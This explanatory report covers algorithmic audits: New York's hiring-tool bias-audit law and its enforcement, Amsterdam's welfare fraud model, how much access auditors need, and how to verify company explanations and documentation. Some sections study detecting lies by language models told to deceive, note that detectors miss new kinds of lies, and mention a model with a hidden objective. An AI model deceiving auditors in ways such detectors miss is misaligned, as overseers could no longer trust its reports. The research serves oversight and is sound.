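New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers tools that screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the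 employer or vendor. The employer can still hire and pay the auditor.

The employer must publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, tell candidates who live in the city about it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

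The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, though the result might help someone sue under other discrimination laws.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's audit rules let the auditor, or a standards body, decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes more detailed criteria for these audits and argues that a rigorous analysis must also cover the company's governance and risk assessment.

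Where the rules do prescribe a calculation, it can miss bias. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure is unreliable because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

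The city's own example of a "culture fit" tool shows how unstable the ratios can be for small groups. Of the 12 Asian women in the example, 25% score above the median, giving them an impact ratio of 0.33. If one more had scored above the median, the ratio would have been about 0.44. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but don't require them to report sampling error.

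Missing data can also hide bias. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They concluded that many of the tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once missing demographic data are taken into account. Suppose an employer selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.90. It also selects 20 of 100 applicants whose sex it doesn't know, and the audit leaves them out. If all 100 were women, the women's selection rate would be 110 out of 300 and the ratio would be 0.73.

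### How many employers complied?

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. After also surveying the employers, the researchers had found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report.

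The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same tool in different ways, and only one would need an audit. An employer without a published report might have no such tool, have decided that the law doesn't apply, or be breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which is true. Of the 26 employers that replied to their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

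The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.80. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them, since a low ratio could attract a discrimination claim. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

The city did little to find out more. The New York State Comptroller called its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. That department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

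The department relied mainly on complaints, a weak method when applicants may not know that a tool screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller found the law allows the department to investigate on its own initiative, but that it rarely did so. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave it no such power. The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

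Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a new data analysis division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much more to test its welfare model, Smart Check, than New York requires of employers. Amsterdam consulted experts, tested for bias, added technical safeguards and asked the people the model would affect for feedback, according to a story published by the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened when outsiders examined the results.

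The model used 15 features to score each application and flagged those scoring above 0.56. None of the features recorded sex or ethnic background, though some could act as proxies. Lighthouse Reports compared four measures of fairness for the city's original model.

| Measure | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of applicants does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
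| False discovery rate | What share of the flags are wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants does the model wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of the applicants who don't need investigating, what share does the model flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate and against non-Dutch applicants on the other three measures. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

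No model that makes mistakes can satisfy all these measures if the groups really differ in how many applications need investigating. The measures are connected by a formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × t

Here p is the share of the group's applications that need investigating, d is the false discovery rate, and t is the share of the applications needing investigation that the model flags. The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If, in both groups, a third of the flags are wrong and the model flags half of the applications that need investigating, the false positive rate is about 22% for Dutch applicants and 38% for non-Dutch ones.

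Vadlamani and colleagues describe the same conflict over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica objected that its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk for defendants of any race.

The data behind Amsterdam's figures also had a problem. The model learned from past investigations, and the city admitted that labeling applications "investigation-worthy" had been partly subjective. If caseworkers had been quicker to apply that label to foreigners, the 60% would reflect some of their bias. So would every measure that counts wrong flags, because the label determines which flags count as wrong.

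The city first tested the model on real applications without letting the results affect anyone. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and did the reverse for the other cases. In further tests, most of the gap disappeared.

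But in the live pilot, from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigation. The city announced in late November that it would shelve the project.

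Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas the old process had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A low cut-off could explain the extra flags but not why the bias reversed. The model was explainable, but that didn't make the failure easy to predict or explain. The city found it only by checking results for new applicants, and any remedy for bias needs this kind of second test.

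Lighthouse Reports got the code and documentation through a public records request. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals by group. This protected the applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign that the city had altered them, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Despite these flaws, the arrangement seems a practical model for other public bodies.

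### Access, data and computing power

Amsterdam's auditors had the code but not the data, while an auditor of a commercial model may have neither. Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from three resources: access to the model's internal activity, data (queries to the model), and computing power. They set up three audit tasks to which they already knew the answers.

| | Measuring a fairness gap | Detecting manipulation | Detecting lies |
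|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do the model's average predictions differ between two groups? | Has the developer passed off the model's answer to another input as the real one? | Is the language model lying in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 for each model |
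| Size of the auditor's network | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access, mainly to one layer |

For each task, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. At the lowest level of access, it received only the model's prediction or reply. At higher levels, it also received the raw score or word probabilities, and then the activations in the model's hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. A larger auditing network represented more computing power. The researchers tried many combinations of the three resources and trained a network 64 times for each combination.

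More queries reduced the error in estimating the fairness gap by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditing network was reasonably large. A larger network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, but more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate from the outputs alone.

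In the manipulation task, the developer cheats by returning the model's answer to a different input. For example, when an auditor asks about an applicant whom a bank's model refuses, the bank might return the result for a similar applicant whom the model approves. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose, so the auditor can notice when those details don't match the query. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

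To test lie detection, the researchers used replies from models told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the auditor's AUC by 0.13 on average, while each additional layer added 0.01 or less. More replies could not fully replace this access. With 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, the auditor reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 with 100 replies and one hidden layer. With 3,000 replies and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98.

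Full access helped the auditor much more on Mistral than on Gemma, because the auditor reached only 0.78 on Mistral from the text of the replies alone, compared with 0.91 on Gemma. A rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the AUC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. In one test, where the model gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, detection was close to guessing. More data often made these results slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the detectors had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor who relied on such a detector could wrongly clear a model that lied in a new way.

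These experiments are a better guide to which resources matter than to how well a real audit would do. The small classifiers had only five inputs and learned from artificial data. The researchers could train their auditing networks on many examples with known answers, which a real auditor would rarely have. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The study didn't test access to a model's parameters, training data or documentation.

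### When is black-box access enough?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. As Diakopoulos summarises it, an auditor can sometimes learn more from a model's parameters, source code and training procedures, and from outside information such as its training data. For example, an auditor with a language model's parameters can test whether retraining it removes its safeguards. The auditing game also supports giving auditors more than black-box access, because the only team that failed to find the model's hidden objective was the one limited to chatting with it.

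Goyal and colleagues' results are compatible with this argument, but they suggest that a single access rule for all audits would be a mistake. These examples from hiring show that the access an auditor needs depends on the question they are trying to answer.

| Question | Access that could be enough |
|---|---|
| Do selection rates differ between groups? | Records of applicants' groups and results |
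| Does the tool score the same résumé differently under another name? | Permission to run the tool on altered résumés |
| Do the answers given to the auditor come from the tool the employer uses? | Records of past decisions to compare them with, or the model's internal activity |
| Did the tool learn from biased decisions? | The training data, and an account of how people labelled them |

An auditor can compare selection rates without black-box access, because the comparison doesn't require running the model. But the employer must have recorded applicants' demographic groups, and many applicants choose not to state theirs.

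An auditor who can't run a model sometimes trains a second model to imitate it, using its past inputs and outputs, and then explains the imitation. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can dispute the result, because a different imitation can give a different explanation. The paper's method instead learns directly from past decisions how much each piece of information about a person helps to predict the model's output. This can include information the model never received, such as race. If race helps to predict the output, the auditor has a reason to look for a proxy for race, though the result doesn't show that the model used one.

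Companies resist giving deeper access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Even black-box access carries some risk, since people have used it to copy models and extract training data. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company could negotiate with auditors, offering more queries or computing power instead of access to the model's internals. That trade could suit an auditor measuring a fairness gap, but it would be a poor one for an auditor who suspects the company of swapping answers and has nothing to compare them with, because extra yes-or-no answers didn't help at all in the experiment.

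## Can an auditor rely on what a company reports about its own model?

An auditor can rely on a company's report about its own model only as far as someone independent can test it. Companies explain individual decisions, for example by giving reasons in a refusal letter. They also write documents about the model as a whole, such as a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. An auditor with access to the model can test many of the explanations with little effort, but outsiders who see only decisions and explanations often can't test them. Documents are often harder to test, because companies leave out important facts or use wording that no evidence could contradict.

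### How a company could issue a false explanation

A bank that refuses a loan has a reason to send an explanation that the applicant can't use against it in court. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The bank could make decisions with one model and explanations with another, or swap the model for certain applicants or after an audit. It could choose LIME settings, such as the neighbourhood size, that make a discriminatory decision look harmless, or send an explanation that LIME never produced.

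An applicant who sees one letter can't detect any of this. An honest mistake would look the same, for example if the bank updated its model but kept generating explanations from the old version.

### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

Suppose a consumer group collects letters from thousands of the bank's applicants, along with the details in their applications. It can't run the model or choose whom to test. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases the group would need to tell whether the explanations match the bank's decisions.

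They treat a local explanation as a region R around one person and a simple rule g that should give the same decisions as the model f inside that region. For example, the bank might write that it refuses people who owe more than £15,000 and have at least two missed payments. The region contains everyone who fits that description, and the rule is to refuse them. The group can look up other applicants in the region and estimate

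local error = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) given that x′ is in R )

where x′ is a random applicant. If 200 other applicants fit the description and the bank approved 10 of them, the local error is about 5%. The group sets a limit, such as 10%, and estimates what share of the bank's explanations reach or exceed it.

The bank could reduce the local error to zero by shrinking each region until it contained only one applicant. The explanation would then be accurate, but the applicant would learn only the decision from it. At the other extreme, a region covering everyone would need a rule as complicated as the model.

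### Why small regions are hard to check

The number of cases the group needs depends mainly on λ, the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that every method of checking has a weakness. For some model and set of explanations, it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

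Here ε is the error the group accepts, which has to be below about 2%, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is very small, the formula is almost proportional to 1/λ, so halving the region's size nearly doubles the number of cases required. The paper also describes a method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ. It splits the cases in half and uses the second half to check the explanations in the first.

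The table shows how quickly regions become too small, assuming that applicants are evenly spread and that each region spans a fifth of the range of every feature it restricts.

| Features that the region restricts | Share of applicants in the region | Expected number among 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20,000 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 800 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 32 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.01 |

With ten features, the region holds about one case in ten million, so the group would need about a billion applicants to find 100 for comparison. Real applicants are not evenly spread, so a region around a typical applicant would contain more people, while one around an unusual applicant could contain fewer.

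Explanations that restrict only a few features are much easier to check. In an earlier example, one anchor for bad loans required only a credit score of 649 or less, which many borrowers have. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can check anchors for tables with few features.

They expect regions to be far too small for models with many features, such as image classifiers. In their geometric example, the cases lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation for a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers a tiny share of all cases. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion. But they did not measure the regions of explanations for real credit models, and the proof concerns the worst case,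 so a particular bank's explanations could be easier to check.

The result does not cover SHAP, because a SHAP attribution doesn't come with a region or a rule. A US refusal letter that lists only "level of debt" doesn't include them either, so the consumer group could not begin this test. Passing the test also doesn't make an explanation trustworthy, because the bank's rule about debt could match every decision in its region without showing that the model also uses postcode as a proxy for race.

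Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, for complex models, only an auditor with more access could verify explanations. An auditor who can run the model can test it on invented applicants instead of waiting for similar people to apply, though some invented applicants may be unrealistic.

### When truthful explanations save an auditor work

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who chooses the inputs and receives a truthful decision and explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether a feature, such as sex, ever changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor could test random pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. If sex changes the decision in 1% of all possible pairs, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one where it does.

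For a linear model, such as a scorecard, a single counterfactual is enough to show which features the model uses. The counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different decision, and it changes each feature in proportion to its weight because that changes the score fastest. Suppose debt has a weight of −4, missed payments −3 and sex 0, all on comparable scales. The counterfactual for a refused applicant might lower debt by 0.8 units and missed payments by 0.6, leaving sex unchanged. If sex had any weight, the counterfactual would change it too.

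This only works if the counterfactual minimises ordinary straight-line distance and can take any value, even a fractional value for sex. Wachter and colleagues chose a distance that favours changing few features. On this scorecard, the resulting counterfactual would usually change only debt, which can be good for an applicant, but the auditor would learn nothing about sex from it.

An anchor can be truthful and still not help the auditor. Suppose a model refuses everyone who owes more than £12,000. For an applicant who owes £20,000, "a debt of £20,000 or more" is a valid anchor, but it doesn't narrow down where the cut-off is. Yadav and colleagues showed that such worst-case anchors give the auditor no information beyond the decisions themselves. With more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear model of people's incomes.

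They also tested decision trees, using the path through the tree as the explanation. If the path doesn't include the feature, the auditor changes one answer on the path to explore another branch. The table gives the average number of queries over 1,000 runs.

| Data and feature | Tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
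| Income, sex | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

The comparison slightly favours explanations. The auditor using paths stops on finding a branch that depends on sex, even though the tree may make the same decision either way, whereas random testing stops only when a decision changes. Even so, the savings on the income and credit data are large.

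The savings depend on the company telling the truth. If it uses a different model to answer all the queries, the auditor can't detect this from the answers alone. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the company could give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

If the decisions are genuine but the explanations might be false, checking the explanations can take more queries than they save. Estimating how often one anchor holds to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take about 740 queries. By comparison, testing about 60 random pairs would give a 95% chance of detecting a feature that changes the decision in 5% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anchors when the company is likely to lie.

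A counterfactual is easier to check in one respect, since a single query shows whether the stated change reverses the decision. It is much harder to show that no smaller change would do so. The auditor can sample inputs closer to the applicant's and look for a different decision, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

*ExpProof* uses cryptography to let an applicant check an explanation while the bank keeps its model secret. One part is a commitment, a string of characters that the bank publishes. It fixes the model's parameters without revealing them, so the bank can't later substitute different ones. The other part is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the bank did a calculation correctly on secret numbers without revealing anything more about them. The procedure has five steps:

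1. The bank publishes commitments to its model and to a secret random number.
2. The applicant sends their details and another random number.
3. The bank runs the model and LIME, using both random numbers to create LIME's altered copies of the application.
4. The bank sends back the decision, the explanation and a proof.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof.

Because the altered copies depend on both random numbers, the bank can't pick copies that give a convenient explanation. A valid proof shows that the committed model produced the decision and that the bank ran LIME on that model with the agreed settings, so the bank can't have swapped models or invented the explanation.

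For small neural networks and standard LIME, creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 applicants would take one server about 104 days. A variant called BorderLIME can give more meaningful explanations by first finding a nearby input with a different decision and explaining the model there. Creating a proof for BorderLIME took nearly five minutes.

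The method was practical in these tests, but the models were tiny. The networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. The results don't show that the method would be practical for a lender's large boosted-tree model, let alone a language model with billions of parameters.

A valid proof also doesn't mean the explanation is faithful. LIME can give different results for different neighbourhoods, and the proof only confirms that the bank used the agreed one. A bank could also train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking LIME explanations, and the proofs would still be valid because the bank would have run LIME correctly. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a further proof of how the bank trained the model.

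### What an outsider can check in a company's documents

Company documents cover matters that individual explanations don't, such as how the company trained and tested its model. Some statements in these documents are much easier to check than others, as these examples from an imaginary bank's model card show.

| Statement by the bank | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| "The model is 82% accurate on a public credit dataset." | Permission to run the model, and evidence that it did not train on the same data |
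| "Approval rates for men and women differed by less than two points last year." | Records of applicants and decisions |
| "We trained the model on loans from 2015 to 2024." | The training data or reliable records of it |
| "We will suspend the model where appropriate." | Nothing would be enough, because the bank decides what is appropriate |

If the bank builds on a language model, it also depends on what that model's developer discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

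Part of the fall may have come from a harder test, since the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

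Companies left out information that an auditor would need to interpret their test results. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a high score may only mean that the model had memorized the answers. Companies also often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size.

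The index measures only whether a company discloses information. An auditor would have far more statements to test at IBM than at xAI, but IBM's score isn't evidence that its statements are true. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into taking part.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, describes a shift towards private disclosure and uneven progress in public disclosure. This shift might help an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, but it wouldn't help an applicant who was refused.

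Vague wording is common even in documents that companies publish to show they are careful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a commitment. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so clearer commitments seem feasible.

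These policies concern risks such as biological weapons rather than unfair loans, and the scores measure only what companies wrote. But companies have an incentive to be vague about any kind of risk. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, and a company is less likely to violate a commitment that leaves everything to its own judgement. A law that penalises companies for breaking their commitments therefore also needs to specify what they must commit to.

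### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

For most high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the company that provides a system will decide whether the system complies before putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 43* shows that the Act, as first adopted, requires this for seven of the eight listed areas, including employment and access to essential services such as credit. The exception is biometrics, where the provider needs an outside assessment if it hasn't fully applied the relevant standards. AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws follows the procedures in those laws, which can involve an outside body.

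The Act calls this self-assessment "internal control". The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the steps in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, uses its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system does too, and checks the design and development process. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

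For a credit model, a declaration of conformity will therefore mean that the provider believes its model complies. The assessment covers much more of how the provider builds and manages its system than a New York bias audit does, but the provider conducts it itself.

The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must consider how well internal control has reduced risks and whether there are enough qualified bodies. It will have little evidence on the first question for some time, because a 2026 EU reform postponed these requirements until December 2027. The reform also amended Article 43, so the details of the procedure may have changed.

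### Proposals for outside assurance

Two proposals from 2026 would have outsiders check more than a company's finished documents. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an "assurance" process that examines how an organisation built a system as well as the results. Assurance can take place at any stage of development, and its main aim is to improve the system rather than to find violations.

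The assessor first works out who is responsible for each stage, from leaders and developers to users and the people affected, and then interviews each group with a separate set of questions. Next, the assessor rates the system against a table of good practices and writes a report with recommendations. In the bank's case, the developers might say that loan officers can overrule the model, while the officers say they never have time to. An auditor who read only the model card would probably miss this.

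Kim and colleagues tried the process on a company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The early results were positive, and the process found problems specific to each system. But Kim and colleagues were running small trials of their own process, and they do not claim to show that better processes cause better outcomes.

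*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for audits of leading AI developers. Auditors depend more on information from the company at the lower levels and could rule out significant deception at the highest. The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Even a good audit today therefore relies partly on the company's own reports, and an auditor should state which ones.

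The paper applies to developers rather than to banks that use their models, but it notes that an audit of a company building on a leading model can be fully credible only if someone has also audited that model. A bank's auditor could test the bank's instructions and records thoroughly and still have to rely on the developer's account of the training data.

There is some evidence that outsiders find problems that companies miss. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and identified safety issues that the developers then fixed. This supports outside testing, but it doesn't show how often companies' reports are wrong. Measuring that would require comparing a company's own results with an independent test of the same claim on the same version of the model.

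### Using a company's own records as evidence

Self-reports are still useful because insiders know things that an auditor could take months to discover, or might never think to ask about. A developer may remember that one branch recorded missed payments differently until 2022. If the model's documentation mentions this, the auditor can check whether applicants from that branch got unusually low scores.

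Some self-reports deserve more trust than others. If a bank's records show that it found a five-point gap between men and women in March and kept using the model, the auditor has good reason to believe them, because the bank had no obvious motive to invent the gap. A favourable result in a document written just before the audit is weaker evidence. Reliably dated test plans and results help the auditor see whether the bank chose its criteria before or after it knew the outcome.

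The explanations a company has issued can also be evidence. Suppose the bank's refusal letters tell each applicant how much lower their debt would have had to be for approval. The auditor can pick 300 letters at random, enter each lower debt into the version of the model that made the decision, and check whether the model approves. If it approves all 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the bank's letters give a reduction that would not have led to approval.

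The auditor should pick the letters, since the bank could otherwise leave out the bad ones. The auditor should also run the original applications through the model the bank supplied and compare the scores with those the bank recorded at the time. If they don't match, the bank may have supplied a different model or altered its records. If they do match, the auditor has evidence about the letters that doesn't depend on the bank's word alone.
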